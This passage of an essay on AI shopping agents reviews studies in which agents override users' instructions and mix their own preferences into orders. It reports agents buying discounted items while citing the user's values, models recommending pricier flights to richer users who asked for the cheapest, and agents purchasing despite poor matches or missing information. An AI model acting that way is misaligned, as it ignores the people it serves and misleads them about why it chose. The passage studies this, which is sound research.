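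The sixteen AI models that Shimizu and colleagues tested often went ahead even when the product was a poor match, or when they had reported that information they needed was missing. They had been told in the prompt that the user didn't want to be contacted unless necessary, which probably encouraged this, but real customers are likely to say the same.

People also differed in when they would let an agent buy for them. After training on a few dozen of one person's answers, a simple program predicted her other answers with a median score of 0.79 out of 1, better than any combination of model and prompt that the researchers tried. What the program learned about a person's limits for clothes did not help it predict her limits for hotels, or vice versa. So even an agent that can predict what a shopper prefers, and when she would let it buy clothes, may not be able to predict when she would let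 it book a room.

Another test is whether agents follow ethical instructions. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had four agents based on models from 2024 and 2025 carry out tasks on copies of well-known websites. Some agents learned that the user held a certain value, such as Schwartz's universalism, and this influenced their choices. For example, agents shopping for a universalist picked organic products.

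But marketing often overrode the instructions. Some agents talked about the environment and then bought the product with the bigger discount. Agents shopping for a frugal user consistently took the first headphones with a discount badge, even when similar ones without a badge cost less. One agent that was supposed to favour innovation reasoned that organic milk was innovative. An agent buying for our egg shopper could therefore choose whichever eggs were on special offer and give her a moral reason.

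When Gebreegziabher and colleagues gave shopping agents no instructions about values, all the milk and headphones the agents chose were among the cheapest 40% on offer. An agent like that would probably buy caged eggs for a shopper it knew nothing about. If another AI later read the order as evidence of the shopper's values, it would mistake the agent's default choice for the shopper's own.

Agents may also misuse what they know about a person's income. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (*Et Tu, Brute?*, 2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles and emails of invented users. Some users were rich and some were poor, but all made the same requests. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to the richer users. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor users. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus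 4.8, the difference was about $20.

Priyanshu and colleagues accept that rich travellers who haven't mentioned price may want a more comfortable seat, but someone who asks for the cheapest flight has said what she wants. Knowing a shopper's budget helps an AI interpret her past purchases, but this experiment shows that it can also lead the AI to ignore her instructions. Setting a maximum price in dollars nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

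### Telling the agent's preferences from the person's

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) offered different AI models the same eight products and found that their choices would produce very different market shares. An agent's order may therefore reflect the model as well as the customer. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) shows when an observer can separate the two influences.

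In his model, u(x) is the person's utility for product x and v(x) is the agent's own. The agent follows the person with probability α, which Suleymanov calls compliance, and otherwise follows its own utility:

P(x) = α × u(x)/(sum of u for all options) + (1 − α) × v(x)/(sum of v for all options)

Suppose the shopper's utility is 3 for caged eggs and 1 for cage-free eggs, so she would choose cage-free 25% of the time. The agent's utilities are the other way round, so it would choose cage-free 75% of the time if left to itself. If α is 0.8, then 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 75% = 35% of its orders are for cage-free eggs. (These numbers are invented.)

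Changing the options can show an observer that two sets of preferences are involved. If the shop adds organic eggs, with a utility of 1 for the shopper and 4 for the agent, the odds of the agent ordering caged rather than cage-free eggs rise from about 1.9:1 to about 2.1:1. The odds would stay the same if the agent followed only the shopper's preferences or only its own, because choices based on either set alone satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

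If the observer also has a record of what the shopper chooses for herself, Suleymanov proves that this change is enough to work out α and both sets of utilities, up to their scale. If the observer has only the agent's orders, and there are at least four products, it is almost always possible to recover the two sets of utilities but never to tell whose is whose. Here are two explanations of the orders in our example:

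| Shopper's utilities (caged, cage-free) | Agent's utilities (caged, cage-free) | α | Cage-free orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0.8 | 35% |
| 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 0.2 | 35% |

The shopper might prefer caged eggs and have an agent that mostly obeys her, or prefer cage-free eggs and have an agent that mostly ignores her. The observer can measure how much the two disagree, but can't tell who wants which eggs without assuming either that α is above one half or that it is below.

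The model also shows why checking that an agent orders the right things isn't enough. An agent that shares the shopper's preferences would place the same orders as an agent that has the opposite preferences but always obeys. If both became slightly less obedient, only the agent with opposite preferences would start ordering things the shopper dislikes.

Suleymanov's paper is purely theoretical and assumes that the shopper's own choices satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Real shoppers often violate this assumption, for example when a shop stocks two identical brands, and an agent that faithfully copied such a shopper could seem to have preferences of its own. The utilities also represent only preferences, so inferring the shopper's morals from them still depends on premise 2. The method works best with a record of what she chooses for herself, which will shrink as she leaves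 more of her shopping to the agent.

### How buying from past purchases can entrench them

An assistant that learns from a customer's order history and also places her orders will soon be learning from its own choices. Suppose our shopper has bought ten cartons of eggs herself, seven caged and three cage-free, and the assistant then orders whichever kind appears more often in her history. After a year of weekly orders, 59 of the 62 cartons in her history are caged. The share of caged eggs has risen from 70% to 95%, although she hasn't made a new decision. If the assistant had instead chosen caged eggs with a probability equal to their share of the history, the share would have stayed at 70% on average, but it would have appeared to reflect 62 of her decisions instead of ten.

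She also no longer looks at the shelf. If she did, she might switch to cage-free eggs in a week when they cost the same as caged eggs, and her choice that week would be unusually good evidence of her values. An assistant that repeats her usual order misses the chance to buy the better eggs and to learn from her choice.

Her preferences may change as well. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that after people choose something, they often value it more and value what they rejected less. This happens mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain. A shopper who had never made up her mind about cages might feel more comfortable with caged eggs after a year of eating them, and the assistant's guess about her would then be more accurate partly because the assistant had acted on it. But this research is about choices that people made themselves, so the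 effect could be weaker when software chooses for them. Kanwal and Tran propose judging an AI partly by whether people would, on reflection, endorse the changes it causes in them.

According to the law firm Cripps, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warns that highly personalised agents may steer consumers in ways they don't fully understand. Amazon lets customers ask its assistant what it remembers about their shopping and correct any mistakes. This is useful, but a customer has to think of asking, and she would see no mistake in "usually buys caged eggs" because it accurately describes her purchases.

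A better safeguard would be to record who made each choice and learn only from the shopper's own. The assistant could also let her choose for herself from time to time, especially when prices change or a new product appears. *Paying to Know* points out that preferences drift and an agent should serve what the user wants now. Suppose the shopper reads about hens at the end of that year and starts choosing cage-free eggs herself. If the assistant counted every carton equally, she would have to choose them 57 times, which is more than a year of weekly shopping, before it ordered them for her. If it gave most weight to her own recent choices, once or twice might be enough.
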